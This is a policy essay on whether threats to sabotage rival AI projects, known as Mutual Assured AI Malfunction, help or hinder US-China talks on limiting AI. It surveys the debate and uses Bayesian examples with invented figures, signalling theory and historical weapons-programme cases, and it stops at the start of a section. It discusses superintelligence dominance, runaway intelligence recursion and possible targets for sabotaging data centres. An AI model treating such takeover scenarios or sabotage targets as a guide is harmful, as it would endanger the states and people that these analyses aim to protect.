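# Early indicators that deterrence against AI projects is helping or harming negotiation prospects

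## The proposal to deter AI projects and the dispute over its effect on talks

Deterrence against AI projects means threatening to disrupt or destroy a rival state's AI project so that the rival does not pursue it. The idea borrows from nuclear strategy, in which fear of retaliation keeps each side from attacking the other. But a state would act against an AI project before any attack, once the rival came close to building a system that others consider too dangerous for one country to control.

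The systems at issue are artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, and superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Building either takes a great deal of AI compute (chips, the data centres that house them and the power that runs them). Foreign states can spy on, hack or bomb facilities that large.

Supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will push rivals, especially the United States and China, to agree on limits. Critics expect it to make rivals hide their projects, cut off contact and retaliate. The threats may also make no difference to talks, either because leaders don't believe them or because they negotiate for other reasons, and this possibility gets less attention than it should.

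### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, and people now debate it under that name. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state that alone held superintelligence could speed up all of its military research at once, and might find a way to disarm other countries' nuclear forces. A state that tried for this and lost control of its system would endanger everyone, including its rivals. Since rivals lose either way, Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that they will act before the project finishes. In this account, rivals most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and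 each generation designs the next, perhaps fast enough to turn a lead of months into one that nobody can close.

The possible actions form an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage, then rises to covert sabotage that degrades a project, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, physical strikes, and wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI. "Superintelligence Strategy" claims that this kind of deterrence already exists, because large AI projects are easy to sabotage and hard to protect, so anyone who seeks a monopoly on AI must expect a rival to wreck the attempt.

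*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the standoff needs deliberate measures to stay stable. It recommends that each government explain its escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities and leaving them unfortified, ideally under a formal understanding like the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their missile defences. It calls on states to accept transparency, including inspections, so that rivals can tell a destabilising project from a data centre that runs AI services for customers.

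The most important claim for negotiations is that "the threat of a maiming attack gives states the leverage to demand transparency measures". Hendrycks and colleagues spend about a paragraph on it. Elsewhere they present it as an advantage that MAIM needs only a shared recognition of the situation, not lengthy treaty negotiations, so talks were something of a by-product in the original design.

### How threats could help talks, and how they could harm them

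Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that deterrence can help negotiations. Governments, they argue, will be slow to let foreigners inspect their most valuable laboratories without a strong reason. The risk of sabotage gives them one, because a state that can show its project is harmless gives its rivals less cause to attack. They add that a wary government will not agree to a halt unless it can detect cheating and stop it, and that the ability to sabotage projects also provides a way to enforce the agreement. Meanwhile, the two sides have to keep discussing where the red lines are, which keeps them in regular contact.

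Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own in return for an American slowdown. That would make a settlement easier for Washington to accept. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, he expects the United States to escalate. Whether deterrence helps talks in this way therefore depends on what the threatening state does with its own programme, which outsiders can at least partly observe.

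Deterrence could harm negotiations through domestic politics and through secrecy. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that opponents could portray an American government that negotiates under a Chinese threat as weak and giving in to blackmail. The government might then turn down a deal that would have served it. They also describe what the United States could do instead of talking, which is to promise massive retaliation, harden its data centres, and deliberately make it difficult for China to judge how far American AI has come. Such concealment would destroy information that a later agreement would need. In his own essay, Delaney writes that if Washington expected China to attack and itself to back down, its best strategy might be not to "(visibly)" race, a qualifier that leaves open racing in secret.

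The effect of a threat on talks also depends on what it demands. Strategists distinguish deterrence, which aims to stop a rival from doing something, from compellence, which aims to make it do something. Telling a rival not to start a recursion is deterrence, while telling it to open its data centres is compellence, and a government that complies with the second demand does so in public. Delaney notes that an American government could hold back and cite its own safety worries as the reason. A government that admits inspectors under threat of a missile strike has no such excuse. Threats may therefore be better at producing quiet restraint than a treaty, and an observer who watched only the negotiations would miss that restraint.

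Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would commit it. That works for deterrence, but covert sabotage also makes bargaining difficult, because a government that cannot tell who spoiled its training run, or whether anyone did, does not know whose demands to meet.

The little evidence that the threats make no difference comes from war games. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that players in two tabletop exercises commonly had the United States and China sabotage each other's projects in secret. Both sides continued their projects, but more slowly. Abecassis calls this a limited sample, and players are a poor substitute for national leaders, but the outcome was neither the agreement that supporters hope for nor the rupture that critics fear.

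Talks can also succeed because both sides are vulnerable, which resembles deterrence but requires no threats. In *防止一场人工智能世界大战* ("Preventing an AI world war"), an opinion article of October 2026, 杨 and 张 argue that AI-assisted hacking leaves even the leading country exposed, which gives both powers a strong motive for mutual restraint. They cite as a precedent the 2015 understanding between Barack Obama and Xi Jinping against commercial cyber-theft. Security firms afterwards recorded a steep fall in attacks from groups in China, but analysts noticed that the fall had begun before the deal and may have reflected a reorganisation inside the Chinese military. It will be similarly hard to show that threats produced any future AI agreement.

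### Objections and replies

Abecassis offers the most systematic criticism. Drawing on the deterrence literature, he sets out seven conditions that a deterrent threat must meet and checks MAIM against each. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to several critics at once and do not follow his list, but they give some answer to most of the conditions.

| Condition | Doubt in the MIRI essay | Answer by Hendrycks and Khoja |
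|---|---|---|
| The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | Capabilities grow in small, general steps; a better coding model is also a better AI researcher | A huge fleet of AIs building the next generation on their own is a clear enough line |
| The deterrer can monitor the line | Even developers cannot predict capabilities well, and foreigners see less | A recursion would probably take months to years, which leaves time to notice it |
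| The deterrer can communicate the line | The 2025 proposal does not define it precisely | Ambiguity can deter as well, and continuing dialogue sharpens the line |
| The deterrer has the capability | Sabotage mostly delays; developers return to an earlier saved version | Frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and most laboratories have lax security |
| The deterrer has the will | Open attacks risk escalation and diplomatic damage | Rising steps on the ladder show resolve, and norms will shift as officials grasp the stakes |
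| The threat outweighs the possible gains | A delay counts for little against the prize of world dominance | Threats still help if they steer the rival to safer methods and make it spend on protection |
| The rival responds to costs and benefits | Fear, ambition or pressure from private firms may override them | In practice no state would bid for dominance at any cost once it expected a firm response |

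The doubt about monitoring is the most damaging objection where talks are concerned. Abecassis says that the claim about leverage is circular, because a state can't credibly punish a rival for crossing the line without first detecting it, and detection requires the inspections that the threat was supposed to win. A state could avoid this problem by threatening targets that are easier to find, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, but that is much closer to blackmail, and he expects states to resist it.

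Hendrycks and Khoja would start with spying and deliberately vague red lines, then refine both as transparency grows. This reduces the circularity but doesn't quite remove it. It also makes the beginning the most dangerous period, because each side knows least about the other then, and a rival's AI progress is hard to observe even under good conditions. Any talks under threat would have to start in that period.

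Wildeford and Delaney argue that mutual assured destruction worked because everyone could recognise a nuclear attack, see it coming, know who had launched it and count on the victim's ability to hit back. Sabotage of AI projects has none of these properties to the same degree. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they meant the analogy only as a teaching aid, because nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on the threat of disruption before a project is complete. They have a point about the mechanics, but it doesn't address the worry that the victim of a "disruption" may itself retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

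*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also concludes that a preventive attack is relatively more likely to be made to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A retitled version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps this second conclusion. This is a difficulty for MAIM, whose central case is a country that has fallen behind and attacks the leader. If the leader is more likely to attack, its threats protect its advantage, and the other side has little reason to read them as an invitation to mutual limits.

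Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that such threats would be believed today. They expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless. They think this could change if a rival's leading systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. On that view, threats become believable only when little time remains to negotiate.

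For the case of an American lead, Delaney gives about 70% to the premise that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. Given that, he gives about 60% to Chinese sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and given both, about 60% to the United States backing down. The probability of the full sequence is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or roughly 25%. These are one analyst's credences, and they leave out the best outcome for a deterrer, in which the threat works without being carried out. Even so, the 25% estimate comes from someone open to the idea of deterrence, and a verified agreement would need further steps after the United States backed down.

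The main alternative comes from Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation. He doubts that superintelligence will arrive in one leap. He expects many uneven steps, none of which would give anyone total dominance or justify an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes formal American and Chinese commitments not to preempt each other's AI progress, backed by public assurances, good intelligence and resilience. He calls this a mirror image of MAIM. He concedes that two governments with so little trust in each other will not put much faith in promises alone. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience and do not try to slow anyone down.

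Mazarr's concept of resilience includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities. To Hendrycks and Khoja, a rival that hardens its projects and dismisses demands for transparency would be confirming its belligerent intentions. Because the same construction site is reassuring under one theory and provocative under the other, nobody can interpret it without knowing which theory the governments hold. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller writes that a state can avert attacks by protecting its projects, threatening retaliation or reassuring its rivals. Governments will probably mix all of these, which will make their conduct harder to interpret.

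Hendrycks and Khoja's best reply is that much of what people dislike about MAIM, such as poor visibility and the temptation to strike early, comes from the race itself and would exist if nobody had ever proposed deterrence. This is a fair defence of MAIM as a description, but it does not settle whether making the threats explicit improves matters. Settling that would require comparing the same race with and without explicit threats, which is impossible because the race will happen only once.

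### What would count as progress in talks

"Negotiation prospects" here means the chance that talks produce a verifiable limit on AI development within a stated period. Most diplomatic news falls far short of that, so it helps to place each event on a ladder of outcomes:

1. Contact: the two sides meet about AI at all.
2. Agreed agenda: they name the same subjects for discussion.
3. Exchange of information: each tells the other things about its AI systems or incidents that the other would otherwise have to find out for itself.
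4. Verification: both accept a way of checking such statements.
5. Limit: both accept a restriction on development which that method can check.

If talks must go through five steps in order, the last being a limit, the chance of a limit is the product of the chances of reaching each step from the one before. If each chance were 70%, a figure used only for illustration, the chance of a limit would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. News that the two sides had met would make the first step certain and raise the chance of a limit to about 24%, so a limit would still be unlikely.

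Governments also skip steps. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The principle does not meet the definition of a limit because it concerns use and came with no means of checking.

The later stages of negotiation, such as verification, are hard to reach for reasons unrelated to threats. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in an arms control "dead zone" because civilian and military systems are so alike that verification would mean prying into both military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI recognisable. So if talks stall between information exchange and verification, sabotage threats are only one possible cause.

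Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are official talks between governments. Track II talks are unofficial and bring together experts, who can explore ideas without committing anyone. In Track 1.5 talks, officials join the experts. The dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019 is Track II, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* (2026). In September 2026, two of its participants, Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, published proposals for a military hotline for AI incidents and red lines around nuclear command systems. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reported no official endorsement from either government.

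Jiang's hotline would be one form of incident channel, a standing line for one government to warn another of a serious AI incident. Such a channel belongs on the third rung. Governments may want one even if they never intend to limit anything, because it can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack.

### Whether any government has made the threat

Up to early October 2026, neither the defenders of MAIM nor its critics point to a government that has declared a policy of sabotaging rival AI projects. This is fair evidence that no such public policy exists, because MAIM's defenders would have every reason to cite one, but it is little evidence about secret policy. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why the world saw no threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Mazarr later judged that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to think in these terms. In Mazarr's view, American officials assumed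 that they led and could stay ahead, and Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual contest in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model.

The closest thing to an explicit American threat came from outside government. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, published a report on what the United States might do if China reached AGI first. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (2026), his options ranged from cyber sabotage to missile strikes, which he called the most dangerous option and the one with the greatest risk of escalation. Headlines left out that warning. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026) ("Crazy proposal") described the proposal to its German readers as saying that the USA should bomb China's AGI data centres. An analyst in Beijing could easily mistake such coverage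 for a sign of official thinking, although Stokes no longer speaks for any government.

The threat exists mainly in papers and in what each side infers from the other's abilities. That inference has some basis because, as Hendrycks and Khoja observe, intelligence services and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, without needing a doctrine about superintelligence. But because nobody has issued the threat, it has no stated condition, and a government that wants to avoid the attack cannot know what it would have to concede.

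Of the coercive measures that governments have applied, chip controls are the closest to the proposed sabotage. This makes events in 2025 and 2026 hard to interpret, because a Chinese decision to hide a project or cancel a meeting might be a response to the controls, a think-tank report, or neither. The hypothesis that sabotage threats have had no effect on talks is therefore initially more likely than the hypotheses that they have helped or harmed them. That assessment would change if a serving official named a foreign AI project that their government would disable and the condition for doing so.

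## Theory: when a signal tells us anything

An event helps an observer only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another, a property analysts call diagnosticity. The three hypotheses here are that sabotage threats help negotiations, harm them or make no difference, and most news about AI rivalry fits all three fairly well. The chapter "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) compares such evidence to a high temperature, which strongly suggests that a patient is ill but does little to show which illness it is.

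### An invented example

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change in belief that an event justifies. Take the probability of each hypothesis before the event, multiply it by the probability of the event under that hypothesis, and divide by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses. For the hypothesis that threats harm talks:

P(harm | event) = P(event | harm) × P(harm) ÷ Σ [P(event | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)]

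The likelihood ratio measures an event's diagnosticity, or how strongly it favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the event under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. A ratio of 1 means that the event should not change their relative odds.

Suppose an observer starts with one third on each hypothesis. All the probabilities in the table are invented.

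| Event | Probability if threats harm | If they help | If they do nothing | Belief in "harm" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threatened state disperses its AI compute | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 37% |
| It cuts off the AI channel soon after an explicit threat, while trade talks go on | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 70% |
| The AI channel stays open after the threat | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 27% |

Dispersal is likely if the state has given up on talks and expects an attack. It is almost as likely if the state wants some insurance while it negotiates, or if it ignores the threat and builds wherever it can get electricity. So the probability of "harm" rises only from 33% to 0.7 ÷ 1.9, or about 37%. An observer could count construction sites for months and change the estimate by only those four percentage points.

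The cutoff is much less likely to happen, but it is six times as likely under "harm" as under "help", and nearly four times as likely as under "no effect". If it happens, the probability of "harm" becomes 0.30 ÷ 0.43, or about 70%. This result depends heavily on the clause about trade talks. If the two governments had stopped talking about everything, the probabilities might be more like 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30, and "harm" would reach only 44%.

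An open channel is weak evidence that threats are not harming talks. In this example, even if threats harm talks, a cutoff follows only 30% of the time, so the absence of a cutoff lowers the probability of harm only to about 27%. Four separate threats with no cutoff would lower it to about 14%, provided that the four episodes were independent.

The open channel also barely separates "help" (37%) from "no effect" (36%). Showing that threats help requires a different kind of event, such as a government admitting inspectors it had refused and giving the risk of sabotage as its reason.

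The conclusion also depends on the starting probabilities. An observer who began with 60% on "no effect" and 20% on each of the other two hypotheses would put about 51% on "harm" after the cutoff. Two people can therefore agree on how diagnostic an event is and still disagree about what has probably happened.

### Words, costs and reassurance

These probabilities depend partly on how hard it would be for a state to produce the event if the hypothesis were false. Robert Jervis, in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), distinguished signals from indices. Signals, in his narrow sense, are statements and gestures whose meaning depends on shared convention, such as a ministry's announcement that it will never negotiate under threat. A dishonest government can send one as easily as an honest one. Indices are behaviour that observers believe is tied to a state's real capabilities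 or intentions, so that it carries some evidence in itself. An example would be the ministry quietly reassigning its whole AI negotiating team. Jervis added that states can learn to manipulate an index once they know that others rely on it.

James Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) explains why costs can make a signal believable. A government can sink costs, by paying for something now whatever happens later, or tie its hands, by making a commitment that would be damaging to abandon. In both cases the signal is informative if the costs would keep a government without the stated intention from sending it.

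Building a protected data centre is a sunk-cost signal. It shows that a state takes the danger of attack seriously, but such a state may still want a deal, so a signal can be very costly and provide almost no evidence about the prospects for talks. A signal that ties a leader's hands bears on talks more directly. A leader who promises a domestic audience never to bargain over AI under threat will lose standing with that audience if he later does so. The promise is therefore evidence that negotiation prospects are being harmed, and also one of the ways the harm occurs.

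Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), applied the same logic to reassurance. A state that wants to show peaceful intentions has to make a gesture large enough that an aggressive state would be unwilling to make it, but small enough that a peaceful state would risk it. The classic example is Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million men. For AI, an offer to let foreign experts watch one large training run would be roughly the right size, while an offer of further dialogue would be too small.

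Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, draws on the strategist Thomas Schelling to note that deterrence also requires reassurance, because the target must believe that it won't be punished anyway if it complies. Observers can therefore check, before the target reacts, whether a threat comes with a promise about what won't be punished. A threat against "dangerous AI projects" in general leaves the target with little to gain by negotiating. Lonergan is doubtful about deterring the development of superintelligence, partly because the deterring state may be unable to define reliable indicators that a rival is close. She adds that secrecy makes AI capabilities hard to display. Both problems push governments back towards relying on statements, which are the least informative kind of evidence.

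### The trade-off between transparency and security

A refusal to allow inspections isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith, even though inspections would be strongly reassuring. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals so seldom agree to avoid the cost of an arms race. Fear of cheating can't be the whole answer, since a state could always let its rival inspect. But inspectors also learn things other than whether the state is complying.

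In their model, state A monitors and state B might arm. B can stay closed, in which case A detects a secret effort with probability τc, using spies and satellites. Or B can open itself to monitoring, which raises the probability to τo. A deal that leaves B closed is possible only if

δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret effort produces the weapon, k is the cost of that effort, and δ is the weight the states give to the future. S is the value the deal saves compared with its collapse. W is B's expected payoff from a conflict once it has the weapon, and V is its expected payoff if the deal breaks down. The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward B stands to lose, which grows as A's detection improves.

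If A's own intelligence isn't good enough, B has to open up, and τo takes the place of τc. But A may then learn so much that it would rather attack than keep the agreement. B therefore has to be open enough for A to trust it, but not so open that it can no longer trust A. Suppose A needs a 60% chance of catching a violation. If B can safely allow the access that would give 70%, they can settle somewhere between. If B can safely allow only 50%, no inspection scheme will suit both of them, even though both would be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

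Three historical comparisons support the model. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached an agreement in the SALT I talks, after satellites had improved what each could see on its own. In the early 1980s, talks on intermediate-range missiles stalled over American proposals for inspections "anytime, anywhere", which American officials also came to think too dangerous. The two sides signed the INF Treaty after they had narrowed inspectors' access. The American scheme included a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman chose these cases and inferred motives from archives and memoirs, so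 the comparisons are not a statistical test. Still, the change in the INF talks is hard to explain without the model.

A sabotage threat can lower the floor by giving B more to lose from being caught, at least if the sabotage would hurt B much more than it would benefit A. This is the supporters' argument about enforcement, and it holds in the model. But the threat also lowers the ceiling, because whatever B discloses for verification helps A choose its targets. Which effect is larger depends on how much an inspection would add to what A already knows.

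Inspections would add little to what a rival knows about a big data centre's location, which a satellite can find, but they could add a good deal about the inside. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors who come to certify the amount of compute could also learn what security systems a site has. Hendrycks and colleagues list cooling, power supply and the software that handles faulty chips as possible targets for saboteurs, and an inspector counting chips would see the first two. So inspections would probably help covert sabotage, which supporters of MAIM would prefer, more than a missile strike.

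*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual sabotage requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep criminals and terrorists from stealing the models, but insecure enough for rival governments to watch and disrupt them. Any state that improves its security against theft also makes its projects harder for rivals to watch and disrupt, whatever it thinks about talks.

Some measures could ease the trade-off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, so that inspectors come across fewer unrelated secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a site and report only whether it complies, but they call this speculative.

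When a threatened state refuses inspectors, it may have lost interest in a deal, or it may want a deal but fear revealing targets. Its counterproposals are more informative. A state that turns down site visits but offers sealed sensors, or access to a single facility, is looking for a level of inspection it can accept. If it rejects every method, it probably isn't.

Iraq in the 1990s shows what can happen when nobody makes that distinction. It obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that both hid weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein. Coe and Vaynman, relying on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute the obstruction to a well-founded fear that the United States would use the inspections to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he had weapons to hide, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

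### Other causes of the same signal

Governments usually threaten each other when relations are already bad, and bad relations also end talks. Threats and broken talks would therefore appear together even if the threats had no effect. A government may also start making threats because it has concluded that the talks are failing. Knowing the order of events helps a little. If the other side began sending more junior officials before anyone made a threat, the threat did not start the decline, although it may have hastened it.

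A signal can also have causes unrelated to the dispute. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing towards superintelligence, when it is actually preparing a national cloud-computing service. The commentary warns that such a mistake could set off an attack. The same mistake could also lead an observer to report that threats had ruined the chance of talks, when a ministry was only carrying out its industrial plan.

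The best remedy for both problems is to compare what the state does under threat with what happens where there is no threat. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of frontier AI training done at small, scattered sites rises by 15 percentage points in the two years after a threat. If the share for ordinary cloud computing, which nobody has threatened, rises by 11 points in the same country over the same period, then power shortages or land prices probably explain most of the change, and the threat accounts for 4 points at most. This comparison assumes that both shares would have risen by the same amount without the threat, which an observer can check against earlier years.

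Countries are harder to compare, since no unthreatened state has an AI programme like that of the United States or China. Comparing channels between the same two governments works better. If the AI channel closes while talks on trade, health and military accidents go on, a general quarrel is a poor explanation. This is why the invented cutoff had a clause about trade talks. Even a good comparison can understate the effect of a threat, because a company that is nervous about its training sites may protect its ordinary ones too.

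Observers can also spoil their own indicators by announcing them. Once a government knows that others treat an open AI channel as proof of good intentions, it can keep the channel open without discussing anything of substance. AI Frontiers expects states under threat of sabotage to spread disinformation that understates their progress. They are also tempted to exaggerate the damage to talks. A threatened government wants the threats to stop, so it has good reason to make a show of cancelling meetings after each threat, even if it plans to return a month later. The state making the threats has the opposite incentive, and its officials will be inclined to present any meeting as a success for pressure. Keeping the indicators secret would reduce the problem, but then outsiders couldn't check whether the observer had changed them afterwards. A reasonable compromise is to deposit the list with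 a third party and publish it later.

Finally, two signals with the same cause should count as one piece of evidence. Suppose the state closes the AI channel and a week later withdraws its scholars from an unofficial conference. An observer who treats the withdrawal as separate evidence, with the same three probabilities as the cutoff, will move from 70% to 91% for "harm". But if a single order from the leadership produced both events, the withdrawal was nearly certain once the channel had closed, whichever hypothesis is true, and the observer should stay near 70%. Newspapers make double counting worse, because ten articles about one cancelled meeting feel like ten pieces of evidence.

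### What intelligence services do, and whether it works

Intelligence services have faced this problem for decades in trying to foresee military attacks. Cynthia Grabo, a longtime US strategic warning analyst, described their practice in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002). In quiet times, analysts list the steps they would expect an adversary to take before an attack. Grabo called each expected step an indicator, and evidence that the adversary had taken it an indication. The lists draw on general logic, history, the adversary's military doctrine and its behaviour in recent crises. For threats against AI projects, analysts have the logic and some history from other weapons, but no doctrine to study and no earlier crisis of the same kind, so any list they write is more of a guess than the ones Grabo's colleagues used.

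To weigh evidence with Heuer's method, an analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then works along each row, judging how well that item fits each hypothesis. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* recommends discarding items that fit every hypothesis equally well, then trying to disprove hypotheses rather than confirm them. It also advises analysts to record any expected evidence that is missing and to rate how easily someone could have faked each item. It calls the method "surprisingly effective". After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons, a 2004 American law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques of this kind.

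Nobody had tested the method properly by then. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) did so with 50 British intelligence analysts in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*. They randomly assigned half to learn and use the method, while the other half worked however they liked. Each analyst had to judge which of four fictitious tribes a detained man belonged to. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and what share of its members had each of 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, so the researchers could calculate the right answer with Bayes' rule.

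The analysts who used Heuer's method did slightly worse than the control group. Their probabilities missed the right answer by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.21 for the control group and 0.33 for random answers. With 25 people in each group, the difference was not statistically significant. But the confidence interval ran from an advantage of 0.02 for the method to a disadvantage of 0.11, so any benefit is probably small. Both groups' probabilities also added up to far more than 100%, averaging 177% with the method and 154% without it.

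The method did make analysts much better at recognising diagnostic evidence. They rated how useful each characteristic was for identifying the tribe, and the researchers compared these ratings with a mathematical measure of usefulness. The average correlation was 0.68 for analysts who used the method and 0.17 for those who did not. Yet among the analysts who used it, those who rated the evidence well were hardly more accurate in their conclusions than those who rated it poorly, because they did not use the diagnostic evidence properly.

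The scoring rule may explain this. The common version of the method adds up only the evidence against each hypothesis. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, one hypothesis has four items strongly in its favour and one strongly against, while another has one weakly in favour, one weakly against and three neutral, yet the second ranks higher. The method also has no step that makes analysts consider how likely each hypothesis was at the start. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) points out that its results will depart from Bayes' rule when the starting probabilities are far from equal. That is a serious drawback here, since "no effect" should start with a higher probability for as long as no government has openly made the threat.

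Simple arithmetic on the analysts' answers did improve accuracy. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, which cut the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction in error to 61%, from 0.23 to 0.09. Most of the gain from averaging came from adding the second and third analysts. Some of the gain was just noise cancelling out, because averaging reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount, but averaging also improved the ranking of the four tribes only when the answers came from real analysts.

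These analysts had 14 months' experience on average and were told to assume that the detainee's answers were true. Real evidence about a rival's AI projects can't be assumed true. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) reports a test of Heuer's method with evidence of varying reliability, and again the method gave no advantage over a control group. It seems sensible to keep the part of the method that works, the row-by-row comparison, and to replace its scoring with explicit probabilities from two or three people who have not consulted each other.

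### Four criteria for every signal

**Lead time** is the interval between a signal and the success or failure of talks that it predicts. It has to be longer than the time a government needs to notice the signal and change course, or the signal comes too late to act on. Signals with longer lead times are often less diagnostic. A closed channel is strong evidence of harm partly because much of the harm has already happened, while early signs, such as a new clause in a construction permit, have many possible explanations.

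**Reliability of observation** is the chance that a reported event happened, and that observers report an event when it happens. Errors of either kind quickly reduce diagnosticity. Suppose observers detect 90% of real cutoffs of the AI channel but also report a cutoff in 10% of the cases where nothing has happened, perhaps because a meeting slipped by a month. In the invented example, a reported cutoff would then raise "harm" to 53% instead of 70%. Physical evidence can also be missed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects the available methods to struggle with data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden, and with training spread over many small clusters. A lack of sightings is therefore weaker evidence about states that have tried harder to hide their projects.

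A signal's **diagnosticity** has to be measured with a separate likelihood ratio for each pair of hypotheses, since a signal may distinguish "harm" from "help" but not "help" from "no effect". Observers should write down the signal's probability under each hypothesis before the event, because almost anything looks expected afterwards.

**Resistance to manipulation** depends on how hard it is for a state to fake or suppress the signal, and on whether it has a reason to. Official statements are easy to fake or withhold, and states have reason to do both. Large construction projects are hard to fake or hide, although a government can still lie about what a building is for. The hardest signals to manipulate are those that many people produce independently for their own reasons, such as researchers' decisions about where to work and whether to publish, but even these lose their value if a government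 can dictate those decisions.

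## Past cases: what appeared first when weapons programmes were threatened

No government has openly threatened a rival's AI project, so the closest evidence about which signs come first is the history of weapons programmes. Four episodes are documented well enough to date the signs. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, a computer worm apparently damaged an Iranian enrichment plant around the end of 2009, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and again in 2026. The Soviet walkout from missile talks in 1983 involved no sabotage, but it is the best-known case of an alarming sign that came before an agreement.

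| Episode | Start | What outsiders saw first | What they learned late | Fate of talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak | 7 June 1981 | Saddam Hussein's call for an Arab bomb, 16 days later | A secret enrichment programme, after ten years | No talks; UN disarmament after the 1991 war |
| Geneva | 22 November 1983 | The Soviet walkout, the next day | Little, since the break was public | Return agreed after 13 months, treaty after 48 |
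| Stuxnet | Late 2009 or early 2010 | Disconnected centrifuges, in February 2010 | The likely cause, after 8 to 10 months | Interim deal in November 2013 |
| Strikes on Iran | 13 June 2025 | Cancelled talks, within two days | The whereabouts of enriched uranium, still unknown after 17 months | Memorandum in June 2026, which soon collapsed |

### Iraq after Osirak

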